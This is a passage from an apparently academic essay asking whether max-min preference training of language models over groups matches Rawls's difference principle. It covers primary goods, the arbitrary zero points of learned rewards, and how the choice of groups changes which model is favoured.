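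The ranking switches when p is about −4.65. At p = −5, A would still rank higher even if B gave the other nine groups a million each, so a very low p has much the same fault as the minimum. But the number of groups still matters, unlike with the minimum. With thirteen other groups instead of nine, B would rank higher even at p = −5. At p = 0 or above, a large enough gain for the others can always outweigh the first group's loss, as long as the first group's reward stays above zero.

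**Extra weight for the worse off** also answers the objection. If the developer counts each point for the worst-off group k times and each point for the others once, that group's loss under B counts for 0.1 × k, against the others' gain of 54. The developer would still choose B for any k below 540. The APPA training method described earlier also gives worse-off groups extra weight, though it adjusts the weights during training.

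Some developers may prefer to set a floor. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that maximise average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. They prove that, in their model, a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. In the ten-group example, a floor of 1.0 allows B. If the floor is 1.05 and the model can behave like A half the time and like B the other half, that mixture is the best policy and gives the other nine groups 5 each. The equivalent weight is 540, so a seemingly moderate floor can imply an extreme exchange rate. Setting the floor at the highest attainable minimum gives max-min with ties broken by average welfare. This rule satisfies strong Pareto, unlike plain max-min, but still selects A.

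Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated the effects of floors from the recorded choices of 2,387 people who had compared language model replies. Under both averaging and ordinary RLHF, some people would have done worse than if the model had chosen between replies at random. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. The ratio of 540 to 1 is invented, but developers could face a choice with real preferences about whether to protect a few people at a large loss to many others.

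### What the rule loses without Rawls

Power means, extra weights and low floors meet the objection because they do not give the worst off absolute priority. A welfarist who wants to keep that priority must argue for it, and can no longer use two of Rawls's arguments.

One is reciprocity, which Rawls applied to people who cooperate to produce what they share. A welfarist rule starts from a list of rewards, which contains no information about who cooperated with whom or what they owe each other. The welfarist can still say that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, but this justifies giving that person's gains extra weight, perhaps a great deal, not ignoring everyone else's losses.

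The other is the argument from the original position. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to any of the ten groups would expect 7.3 from B and 1.91 from A, with almost the same worst case. This choice does not meet Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule, because the person knows the probabilities and has good reason to care about getting 8 instead of 2. If 1.0 were intolerable, 1.1 would be little better. Without Rawls's further assumptions about what is at stake and what people can honestly commit themselves to, the veil of ignorance favours B.

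In return, the welfarist can adjust the rule. A developer who judges max-min only by its results and thinks A is the wrong choice can change p from minus infinity to 0 without giving up any principle.

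## Whether a learned reward can stand in for primary goods

A developer who calls max-min training Rawlsian is replacing Rawls's primary goods with group rewards, which reflect people's preferences between replies. Rawls thought preferences were the wrong thing to measure. Even if he was mistaken, the training data do not put different groups' preferences on a common scale.

### Why Rawls measures primary goods

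In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want. This left it unclear whether the list depended on human psychology or on a moral view of what citizens are. In the 1990 preface, Rawls chose the moral view, writing that primary goods meet people's needs as citizens "as opposed to their preferences and desires".

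Rawls gives the full argument in his 1982 essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods*. He assumes that citizens have two overriding interests, in being able to cooperate with others on fair terms and in being able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Each primary good is on the list because it serves these interests. Freedom of conscience, for instance, lets people reconsider what they believe, and money is useful for almost any aim. Rawls adds that a survey of what people usually want would not settle the list. A reward model summarises roughly that kind of survey, covering which replies people like.

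Primary goods also give people a measure they can check. Citizens with different religions and ambitions won't agree on whose life is going better, but they still have to settle what they owe each other. They can find out whether the law protects freedom of conscience, or what unskilled workers earn, without knowing anyone's state of mind. Nobody can check a group reward this way, because it comes from a neural network and people outside the group can't tell whether a score of 2 is bad.

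Rawls looks at needs, so the strength of a desire makes no difference. He points out that under religious toleration, it doesn't matter how strongly some people object to other people's worship. A reward model does reflect such feelings. If most members of a group choose replies that mock a minority religion, a policy that never writes such replies will earn a lower reward from that group, which could then become the group with the lowest reward.

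Rawls proposes primary goods as a measure only for judging the basic structure. He says we choose birthday presents by what will please, while doctors go by medical need. A developer could answer that choosing a chatbot's style is more like choosing a present than writing a constitution, so preferences are the right thing to measure. That may well be true of style, but this defense of group rewards abandons primary goods as the measure.

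### The group that is hardest to please

In the 1982 essay, Rawls also discusses an objection that he traces to Arrow's review of his book. One person is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If both have the same income, the second is much less satisfied, yet they are equally well off by an index based on income.

Rawls replies that people help form their own tastes, and that it is fair to hold them responsible for those tastes. People with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years to what they could expect to afford. Rawls thinks it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the consequences of poor foresight or self-discipline. He calls this a social division of responsibility, in which society provides fair shares and individuals fit their aims to them.

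Max-min over rewards has the opposite effect. Suppose two groups have the same income and education, and their scores are comparable:

| | Easily pleased group | Hard-to-please group | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Elaborate replies | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The max-min objective favours elaborate replies. The easily pleased group loses two points so that the other group can gain one, only because the other group is harder to please. Judged by primary goods, the two groups are equally well off, so the hard-to-please group has no special claim.

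A rule based on the minimum can also encourage exaggeration. Park and colleagues give an example in which people state what share of support each of two answers deserves. One person gives the first answer 60 per cent, and everyone else gives it 20 per cent. The rule takes the lowest share that anyone gave each answer, here 20 and 40 per cent, and rescales the two to add up to 100, so the first answer gets 33 per cent. But if its one supporter claims to give it 87 per cent, the lowest share for the second answer drops to 13 per cent, and the first answer gets the 60 per cent that person wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect of their answers on others, so that answering honestly is in their interest. Their example combines stated opinions instead of group rewards, but it shows how a minimum can give one dissatisfied person great influence.

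The argument about expensive tastes does not cover every group that is hard to please. Some people need simple words because they had little schooling, and some need short replies because they use a screen reader. They can't be expected to adjust as the wine lover can. A reward model fitted to choices does not separate these needs from a taste for elaborate prose, so max-min training may help disadvantaged people in some cases only by chance.

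The opposite mistake is also possible, because people who are used to poor service may be easy to please. If speakers of a language that AI models handle badly have learned to expect little, a mediocre reply may satisfy them, and training that prioritizes the least satisfied group would then favour another group. An index of primary goods avoids both mistakes because it does not change with what people want or expect.

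### The missing zero

The table above assumes that a score of 2 means the same for both groups. Annotators' choices can't establish this, because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fix each group's zero point, so the data can show which reply a group prefers but not whether the group is hard to please.

The table below shows what adding a constant to one group's scores can do:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Max-min choice |
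|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Group 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 1 | B |
| Group 2 with 5 added | 5 | 7 | |
| Lowest reward after the change | 3 | 1 | A |

The formula predicts that group 1 picks A, and group 2 picks B, 88 per cent of the time, both before and after the change. The two groups' choices are symmetric, so together they favour neither reply. The max-min choice switches from B to A only because the developer added 5 to one row.

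Letting the model alternate between the replies does not solve the problem. Suppose a policy writes A with probability p, and the developer has added c to group 2's scores. Leaving out the KL penalty, the group rewards are:

group 1: 1 + 2p

group 2: 2 − 2p + c

Group 1's reward rises with p and group 2's falls, so the minimum is highest where the two rewards are equal, at p = (1 + c)/4. The best policy writes A a quarter of the time if c is 0 and half the time if c is 1. It never writes A if c is −1 and always does if c is 3. Every mixture of the two replies is the max-min policy for some value of c, and the annotators' choices are equally consistent with all of these values.

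In their proofs, Chakraborty and colleagues treat a reward as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and reply. A feature that is the same for both replies, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out, so its weight can't be learned from annotators' choices. The weight, and so the constant, may then depend on accidents of training, such as the reward model's random starting values. Because annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, the constant can also vary from one prompt to the next. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm nevertheless finds the lowest group by comparing the groups' average scores directly.

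Ordinary RLHF avoids this difficulty. With a single reward model, adding 5 to every score raises every policy's expected reward by 5 and leaves their ranking unchanged. An average over groups also preserves the ranking, since adding 5 to group 2's scores raises the average for both replies by 2.5. Developers who replace the average with the minimum therefore need to know how the groups' reward levels compare, which they didn't need to know before.

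Softer rules have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the logarithmic rule that Park and colleagues use, adding c to one group's rewards multiplies that group's term by exp(α × c). With α at −1 and c at 5, the factor is about 0.007, so the group nearly drops out of the calculation. One of the rule's axioms covers adding the same constant to everybody's rewards, but the constants added to learned rewards can differ between groups. Park and colleagues subtract the reference policy's score during training, but only after combining the individual rewards, which is too late to remove the differences.

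Rawls left economists some room to use his principle with other measures. In a footnote to the 1982 essay, he calls it a "serious misunderstanding" to interpret the difference principle as maximin utility, but adds that this need not affect the principle's use in economics or social choice theory if an index of primary goods has the required formal properties. Defenders of group rewards can't rely much on this concession, because a maximin formula requires levels that can be compared between groups.

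### What a large gap means

A developer who found the right constants would still have to interpret the size of the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a group that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time has a gap of 0.4 points between them, and a group that picks A 95 per cent of the time has a gap of 2.9. The second gap is about seven times as large, but this does not necessarily mean that the second group cares seven times as much.

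*The Sign Estimator* suggests that people who choose very consistently may care the most or be the best informed. They may also have read the replies more carefully. The consistency of a group's choices also depends on how much its members agree. If six of ten members always pick A and the other four always pick B, the group's gap is 0.4, though every member may feel strongly. The gap is the same if all ten can hardly tell the replies apart and each picks A 60 per cent of the time.

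Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a more general formula that separates the strength of a preference from the consistency of choice:

probability of choosing a reply is proportional to exp(k × U)

U is the reply's utility to the person, and k is how reliably the person chooses what has more utility. When k is 0, the choices are random. k and U appear only as a product, so the person's choices alone can't separate them. A utility gap of 2 with k at 1 and a utility gap of 1 with k at 2 both give an 88 per cent chance that the person picks the better reply. Developers usually set k to 1 for everyone, which assumes that all groups choose equally reliably.

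*The Sign Estimator* makes the same assumption about reliability, and also assumes an "outside option" that is worth zero to every user. Together these assumptions would supply both a unit and a zero. For a chatbot, the outside option might be a refusal to answer. But refusing to answer a medical question hurts someone who can't afford a doctor more than someone who can call one. Treating the refusal as equally good for both would assume part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

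Even a perfect scale for preferences would not show how preferences relate to welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that combining elicited preferences may not track what is valuable, good for people or morally acceptable. People's choices vary with how a question is framed. Annotators may also be answering a narrow question, such as which reply is more helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that training methods treat such answers as all-things-considered preferences. Someone filling in a tax form might prefer a reply that praises their work to one that points out an expensive mistake, and training on that choice would raise the reward for the reply that left them worse off.

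### Measuring from a different starting point

Developers can remove the arbitrary constant by setting a separate zero point for each group's reward. OpenAI did something similar with the single reward model for InstructGPT, shifting it so that replies written by annotators scored zero on average. With several groups, developers could set zero at each group's reward under the reference policy, so that its result is its gain from training. They could instead set zero at the group's reward under the best policy for that group alone, so that its result is a shortfall. A third option is to divide the group's gain by the largest gain it could have had.

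These measures can disagree. Suppose the reference model always writes the same reply, and a developer scores that reply zero for both groups. On this scale, group 1 scores A at 4 and B at 0.5, while group 2 is nearly indifferent and scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.4.

| Measure | Reply A, groups 1 and 2 | Reply B, groups 1 and 2 | Better for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the reference | 4 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.4 | B |
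| Shortfall from own best | 0 and 0.1 | 3.5 and 0 | A |
| Share of largest possible gain | 100% and 75% | 12.5% and 100% | A |

Adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes none of these figures, so each measure avoids the problem that the scores have no fixed zero. The measures differ in how they treat a group with small gaps.

**Gain over the reference** favours B, because group 2's gains are small whatever the model does. Group 1 therefore loses most of its benefit for a difference that group 2 barely notices. If group 2 is just less reliable, with k half as large as group 1's, its scores should be doubled. The lowest gain would then be 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, so the measure would favour A. This measure also favours whatever the reference model already does. In the earlier example of mirror-image groups, any move from an even mixture of A and B makes one group worse off, so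 the best minimum gain is zero and training changes nothing. The same would happen if the reference model already wrote A nine times in ten. Rawls judges inequalities against an equal division of primary goods, and there is no similar reason to consider a trained model's existing habits a fair starting point.

**Shortfall from each group's own best** is how Chakraborty and colleagues measure loss in their theorem about pooled training, but their max-min objective uses raw rewards. Minimising the largest shortfall would fit their criticism of pooled training better, although developers would have to train a policy for each group to learn the highest reward it could get. This measure favours groups with large gaps between their rewards for different replies. If group 1 prefers reply A and group 2 prefers reply B, each by 2 points, the best policy writes each reply half the time. If group 2's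 gap is 4 points, the policy writes A only a third of the time. The problem of expensive tastes also returns in a new form, because a group can have a large shortfall simply by wanting something that no shared model could reasonably provide.

Multiplying a group's scores by a constant does not change its **share of the largest possible gain**, so this measure does not depend on k. But it treats every group as having the same amount at stake, so a group whose best reply is barely better than the reference counts as much as one whose best reply is much better.

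Park and colleagues mention another option from bargaining theory, subtracting each person's lowest possible reward. For a language model, the lowest-scoring reply is likely to be abuse or gibberish. The zero point of each person's scale would then depend on how a reward model scores text that annotators may never have compared.

Each repair is an improvement because it replaces a hidden assumption about scale with an explicit one. But choosing between the repairs requires judging which groups have more at stake, and annotators' choices between replies do not show this.

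One response is to ask people for it directly. Arrow suggested that we compare our situation with another person's by imagining ourselves in their place, with their tastes and abilities as well as their circumstances. In his 1982 essay, Rawls contrasts a measure of this kind with his own:

satisfaction = u(circumstances, personal characteristics)

index = f(primary goods, features that all citizens share)

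In the first formula, everyone must agree on a single function u that covers every difference between people. The second omits tastes, so two people with the same primary goods always have the same index. Group rewards fit neither, because each group has its own function and nothing connects them.

Agreement on u seems possible for some replies. A developer could ask annotators whether they would rather be a beginner who gets a doctoral-level answer or an expert who gets a primary school one, and many would probably choose to be the expert. Rawls doubts that such comparisons could extend to whole ways of life. He imagines a society in which some people value the quiet contemplation of nature and others value risk and competition. Each group sees the other's life from its own standpoint, and they have no shared basis for saying who is better off. He argues that to agree on u, people would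 have to treat even their deepest loyalties as features to change whenever a different character would bring more satisfaction. Arrow himself was uneasy about reducing a person to a list of qualities in this way.

### Objections to primary goods

None of this proves that primary goods are a good measure. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) makes the best-known objection, that they take "little note of the diversity of human beings". People differ in health, body size, climate and working conditions, so they need different amounts of the same goods. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have the same income as a neighbour but be able to do much less with it. Sen proposes comparing people's basic capabilities, meaning what they are able to do, such as moving around or taking part in the life of the community.

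Sen's objection raises a difficulty for Rawls but does not favour group rewards. Sen also objects that a measure of satisfaction would give no claim to help to a disabled person who, because of a cheerful disposition, is as satisfied as anyone else.

Rawls concedes part of the point. He assumes that all citizens have physical and mental capacities within a normal range, and he sets aside special medical needs. He thinks a legislature could perhaps decide how much to spend on ordinary illness, and that if even this proves unworkable, the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned. For the harder cases, he suggests that Sen's capabilities may be an essential complement to his index of primary goods.

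In his 1973 review, Arrow argued that once there is more than one primary good, combining them into an index is in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare. Suppose the worst-paid workers could have either $20,000 a year and no say in how their workplace is run, or $18,000 and a real say. An index has to put a value on having a say. If that value comes from the workers' own preferences, the index seems to depend on welfare after all.

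Rawls replies that people in better-off positions often have more of every unequally shared good, in which case they rank higher whatever the weights. The index therefore matters mainly for choosing between different packages for the least advantaged. In §15 of *A Theory of Justice*, he suggests taking up their standpoint and asking which package it would be rational to prefer, and he admits that this involves "intuitive estimates". That seems to concede much to Arrow. The 1982 essay relies less on preference and ranks the goods by how well they serve citizens' two overriding interests. This supports putting liberty before income, but it helps little in deciding whether a say at work is worth $2,000.

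An index that counts only income avoids the weighting problem but creates another. It ranks the $20,000 job above the $18,000 job even if all the workers would rather have the $18,000 job and nobody else is affected. Allan Gibbard proved in 1979 that the difference principle conflicts with the Pareto principle when income is the only good it counts. Rawls does not think this conflict is serious, because he gives the Pareto principle a subordinate role, especially when it is about satisfying preferences.

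Charles Plott and Douglas Blair also published impossibility results about the index, in 1978 and 1988, which resemble Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings. For example, if some of the workers prefer the higher wage and others prefer the say, a single index must go against one group's preferences. Giving each worker a personal index would respect everyone's preferences, but the indexes would no longer show whether one worker was better off than another.

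Under group rewards, each group has its own index, fitted to its own preferences, so developers cannot compare levels between groups. Rawls uses one index for everyone and accepts that it will sometimes override what people want. His choice is easier to defend for a principle that gives priority to the worst off, because applying the principle requires comparing groups to identify who is worst off.

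### A reward signal closer to an index

A reward that resembled an index of primary goods would use the same measure for every group and would cover things people need whatever their aims. Consider an assistant that helps people apply for state benefits. Its developers could record how well each group likes the replies, and also how many people in each group go on to submit a correct claim. The figures might be:

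| | Group reward | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced claimants | 2 | 90% |
| First-time claimants | 5 | 55% |

Under the max-min objective, training would focus on the experienced claimants, who are demanding but get their money. If the developers maximised the lowest rate of correct claims instead, training would focus on the first-time claimants. The percentages have a natural zero and the same unit for both groups, and an outside body could check them. The survey scores in the APPA experiments also share one scale, but they measure how accurately a model predicts opinions, which is not a good that everyone needs whatever their aims.

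The rate of correct claims is arguably closer to Sen's measure than to Rawls's, because it depends on what people manage to do with the replies. A measure nearer to primary goods would cover what the assistant makes available, such as whether it gives equally accurate information about legal rights in every language and whether it costs the same. It might also include contemptuous replies, since Rawls's list of primary goods includes the social bases of self-respect. A group that received accurate information but could not understand it would count as well served on the primary-goods measure but badly served on Sen's.

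Combining accuracy, cost and respect would bring back the index problem on a small scale. Rawls's first reply to Arrow would sometimes be enough, because a group that does worse on all three is worst off whatever the weights. Otherwise, somebody has to set the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate the standards for an AI system according to its role, and they suggest asking people for judgements about principles as well as preferences.

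Human feedback could still supply the reward. Developers could ask annotators which reply better provides what a person would need whatever their aims, rather than which reply they like, and fit one reward model to everyone's answers. They could then use that model to score each group's replies separately. Annotators would also disagree about needs, and pooling their answers could again neglect a minority whose needs the majority doesn't understand. But adding a constant to this single model's scores would shift every group's score equally, so it could not change which group was lowest.

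## Which group counts as the worst off

To decide whose result to raise, developers have to choose both a measure and a way to divide people into groups. The group with the lowest reward may not be the one with the fewest primary goods, in which case max-min training and the difference principle can favour different models.

### The positions Rawls compares

In §16 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that a society has far too many positions to compare them all, since even farmers can be divided into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and farmers who work large tracts of land. He compares only the starting places that the basic structure gives people, because the structure's effects are profound and present from birth. He generally leaves out positions that people enter voluntarily.

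Rawls says that, for the most part, each person holds two relevant positions. One is equal citizenship, the standpoint for judging basic liberties, fair opportunity and matters such as public health, where everyone has much the same interest. The other is a place in the distribution of income and wealth, which is where the difference principle applies. Rawls assumes that people with more authority and responsibility are generally better off in other respects too, so income and wealth are enough to identify the positions.

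Rawls allows for more positions in some cases. If a society assigns basic rights unequally by sex, race or culture, those characteristics also define starting places, because people cannot change them. An inequality that favoured men would then have to benefit women and be acceptable from their standpoint. He thinks such inequalities seldom pass this test, so a just society should ordinarily need only the smaller set.

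Rawls finds it hard to say who is worst off. He roughly identifies them as the people who have fared worst in three respects: the class they were born into, their natural talents and their luck in life. He suggests two ways to define the group in practice. One is to pick a social position, such as unskilled worker, and count everyone with about that income and wealth or less. The other is to count everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. If the median income is $50,000 and unskilled workers earn $30,000, a person on $28,000 is among the least advantaged by the first definition but not by the second. Rawls admits that any procedure will be somewhat ad hoc.

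Rawls compares typical occupants of social positions, rather than named individuals, because he is judging a system of rules. If the rules are fair, what each person ends up with depends on what they do under them, and nobody has to track every change in each person's circumstances. In one example, free trade harms the workers in a particular industry. Their loss does not count against free trade if the policy is desirable from the standpoint of equal citizens or the least advantaged. Rawls contrasts this approach with dividing a fixed stock of goods among definite individuals whose desires are known, a problem he calls allocative justice. Max-min training starts closer to that problem because it uses the recorded preferences of particular annotators.

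### How broad the least advantaged group is

Leximin gives priority to whoever is in the single lowest place. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, argue that Rawls intended something different. They quote the 1971 edition, where he calls the difference principle a "limited aggregative principle" and denies that the parties think of the least advantaged as literally the worst-off individual. The revised §16 omits those words but keeps both ways of defining a broad group.

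On this reading, the total or average benefit to the whole least advantaged group takes priority over any benefit to people above it. Within the group, one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Suppose the group has two members, who get 1 and 10 under one arrangement and 4 and 5 under another. The first arrangement has the higher average (5.5 against 4.5), but leximin favours the second. It would therefore be a mistake to equate the difference principle with leximin, as is commonly done.

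However, Tungodden and Vallentyne also prove that the broader reading is hard to apply consistently if the cut-off is some percentage, up to 100, of average or median benefits. The table below gives an example with three people, counting anyone below the average as least advantaged.

| Arrangement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Least advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 22 | 11 | Persons 1 and 2 |
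| B | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.3 | Person 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | Person 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | Persons 1 and 2 |

1. B is more just than A, because person 1 gains, person 2 loses nothing, and person 3 is outside the least advantaged group in both.
2. C is more just than B, because person 1 gains and is the only member of the group in either.
3. D is more just than C, because everyone gains.
4. If the group's average decided between A and D, A would be more just, by 5.5 to 4.5. The ranking would then go round in a circle.

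To avoid the circle, the principle must not rank A above D, even though A does more for the group as a whole. In general, with this kind of cut-off, the principle must never rank an arrangement with a lower minimum above one with a higher minimum if the worst-off people are below the cut-off in both. Half the median is such a cut-off, so one of Rawls's definitions leads to something close to leximin. He could reply that the proof requires the principle to rank every conceivable distribution, while he meant it only for those that a just society could produce.

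Other cut-offs allow averaging. Tungodden and Vallentyne think the most promising kind sets a line relative to the lowest level, such as five units above it, and counts benefits only up to that line. A distribution of 1, 5 and 10 then has a line at 6 and scores 1 + 5 + 6, or 12. A distribution of 2, 2 and 10 has a line at 7 and scores 2 + 2 + 7, or 11, so it ranks lower despite its higher minimum. They could not establish whether this still works when both distributions must use the same line.

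If Rawls meant the worst-off group, judged by an average over its members, then max-min over groups is closer to the difference principle than a rule about the single worst-off person would be, because a group reward is also an average over members. But the result then depends heavily on who is in each group.

### How preference training draws its groups

People in the same MaxMin-RLHF cluster share a taste in replies but may have nothing else in common. The clusters also depend on which replies the annotators saw. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four replies from 21 language models. On average, only 30 per cent of the sets included a reply that reflected survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. If annotators never see such a reply, no clustering method can use their choices to identify who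 would have preferred it. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 53 per cent.

With simulated personas, researchers do not need to recruit anyone, but each group is then a description they wrote themselves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such simulations match real people. They had GPT-4o play each participant in a study, using the participant's demographic details and written statements about their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The simulated participants picked the real person's favourite of four models 32 per cent of the time when they held their own conversations with the models, and 40 per cent of the time when they read the real person's conversations instead. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and people's own ratings matched their rankings 69 per cent of the time.

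Other researchers group people by country, as Ramesh and colleagues did. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, but they stress that people disagree even within a town or a family. When they applied direct preference optimisation to data that reflected this disagreement, the model increasingly favoured the most common opinions and fitted the least common ones less well. Pooling everyone's choices can therefore cause the same problem within each group.

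The remaining option is to define groups by demographic category. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people and includes census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to serve as units for combining preferences. Among the American groups in the APPA experiments, people without a high school diploma come closest to a social position in Rawls's sense, because education affects what people can expect to earn.

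### Whether social position predicts preferences

If poorer people mostly liked the same kinds of reply, a clustering algorithm might find them without data on income. There is little direct evidence on income and class, but studies of other characteristics give little reason to expect poorer people to share preferences in this way.

In the largest study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models in conversation. They recruited people by age, ethnicity, politics and country, but not by income or class. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

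Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much better a model predicts someone's ratings when it has their demographic details. In their larger data sets, these details helped substantially only with political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive, and made little difference for hate speech or toxic language. Clusters based on people's earlier ratings predicted more than the best demographic grouping of similar size. For political opinions and toxicity, two clusters captured 51 and 60 per cent, respectively, of the useful information about raters. The study also covered preferences between chatbot replies, but that data set was too small for firm conclusions.

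Results from real users are similar. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries rate their conversations with several models from 0 to 100. Models given the user's age, gender, employment status and similar details averaged 52. A model trained on each user's own past ratings averaged 65, though much of the difference arose because the models given personal details wrote shorter replies. A model trained on everyone's ratings together scored only about 1.5 points below the individually trained one. The participants' preferences may therefore have overlapped much more than those of the opposed groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments.

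Country is also a rough guide to people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and offered them replies that reflected different values. In every country, substantial numbers of people preferred each combination of values tested.

The closest evidence on economic position is about attitudes to work rather than chatbot replies. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) reports that respondents' age, gender, job level, education and employment type did little to help language models predict most of the workplace attitudes it covered.

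Age and politics predict preferences best in these studies, but Rawls has little reason to treat either as a relevant position. He compares prospects over a whole life, and anyone who lives long enough passes through every age group. People also choose their political party. A developer who looks for the groups with the most distinctive preferences is therefore likely to choose groups that are a poor guide to who is disadvantaged.

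### Professionals and newcomers

Suppose a city has to choose one of two versions of an assistant for all its residents. Policy P explains every step of a wage claim or a housing application. Low-paid newcomers like this, but professionals find it tedious. Policy Q gives shorter answers that skip some steps.

| | Professionals' reward | Newcomers' reward | Professionals' index of primary goods | Newcomers' index of primary goods |
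|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.2 | 0.6 | 80 | 22 |
| Policy Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 81 | 21 |

Max-min training picks Q, because Q's lowest reward is 0.5 and P's is 0.2. It treats the professionals as the worst-off group under P, although they have almost four times as many primary goods as the newcomers. The difference principle favours P, because the newcomers are the least advantaged under either policy and get 22 under P but 21 under Q. Choosing Q would leave the newcomers with less so that the professionals, who already have far more, could gain slightly.

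These figures are invented and rest on the assumptions that the rewards share a scale and that an assistant can affect people's prospects, for instance by helping more newcomers recover unpaid wages. The two rules would agree if the newcomers also had the lower reward under both policies and preferred the policy that did more for their prospects, but nothing in the training method makes this likely.

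### What splitting a group does

The outcome of max-min training also depends on how finely developers divide people. Suppose group X has a reward of 0.5 and group Y has 0.4, so Y is the worst off. The developers then split X in half and find that the two halves have rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The half with 0.2 is now the worst-off group, although neither the model nor anybody's preferences have changed.

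A split can also change which model wins:

| | X, first half | X, second half | Y | Lowest reward with X whole | Lowest reward with X split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

Max-min favours model 1 if X counts as one group and model 2 if X counts as two. In both cases, a group's reward is the average of its members' rewards, so splitting a group can never raise the minimum, because at least one part's average must be at or below the whole group's. The minimum stays the same if the parts have identical preferences, as in the earlier example of a majority divided into nine.

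If developers put everyone in a single group, the max-min objective maximises the average. If they treat each person as a separate group, it becomes the rule that Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to Sen. The number of clusters determines where a model falls between these extremes, so choosing it is a decision about fairness as well as a technical one.

Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal errors that an overall average hides, but it also makes estimates of what each group wants less certain, because each group contains fewer people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example of such an error. Two equally large groups choose an answer 80 and 20 per cent of the time, while a model predicts 20 and 80 per cent. The model's overall prediction of 50 per cent is correct, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

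Rawls's principle is sensitive to grouping too. If he divided unskilled workers by region, those in the poorest region would become the least advantaged. He limits the problem by counting only a few social positions as relevant. On Tungodden and Vallentyne's reading, he also averages over a broad group, which limits it further. His choice of positions is partly arbitrary, but he bases it on how institutions shape people's prospects. The clustering algorithm has no information about those prospects and forms its groups from the same preference data it uses to estimate their rewards.

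### Defining the groups by social position

A defender of the Rawlsian label could reply that developers do not have to use clusters. They could instead ask annotators about income, wealth and occupation, and fit one reward model to each social position.

This change alone is not enough. The professionals and newcomers in the example are already social positions, and max-min training still picks Q. The change could also remove the protection for minority tastes that makes the method attractive. Suppose 60 per cent of professionals and 60 per cent of newcomers prefer short replies, while the rest prefer long ones equally strongly. The two groups' choices would look the same, so their reward models would rank replies the same way. Training would then favour short replies, much as pooled training does, and people who prefer long ones would lose in both groups. Developers could divide each position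 again by taste, but the resulting groups would be smaller and their reward models less accurate.

The developers would also have to use primary goods, not rewards, to decide which position is the least advantaged. The table shows the effect of taking each further step towards Rawls:

| What the developers compare | Policy P | Policy Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest reward of any social position | 0.2 | 0.5 | Q |
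| The reward of the position with the fewest primary goods | 0.6 | 0.5 | P |
| The index of primary goods of that position | 22 | 21 | P |

Comparing policies by the newcomers' reward alone also means that the missing zero point no longer matters, because adding a constant to all the newcomers' scores would raise the scores of P and Q equally. Rawls makes a similar point in §15, where he says that once we know which position is lowest, we need to judge only whether its occupants do better or worse, without comparing them with anyone else.

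But this is no longer max-min training over group rewards. One assistant is very unlikely to raise the newcomers above the professionals in primary goods, so every update would use the newcomers' reward model. Developers would be training the assistant for a single group, chosen from economic data before training began.

Fixing the group this way identifies the people Rawls had in mind, but it does not ensure that the model benefits them. Suppose the newcomers found P's long explanations discouraging and gave it a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.6, while its effect on their wages and housing stayed the same. They would then give Q the higher reward, 0.5 to 0.4, even though their index of primary goods would still be higher under P.

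## Whether the difference principle can govern a single model

Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's main institutions taken together, but developers would be applying it to a single language model, even if they measured primary goods and identified the right social position. He defended this limit against Harsanyi, who thought the principle gave terrible results when people used it to share things between individuals. Writers on AI now disagree about which AI systems, if any, the principle applies to under this limit.

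### Why Rawls stops at the basic structure

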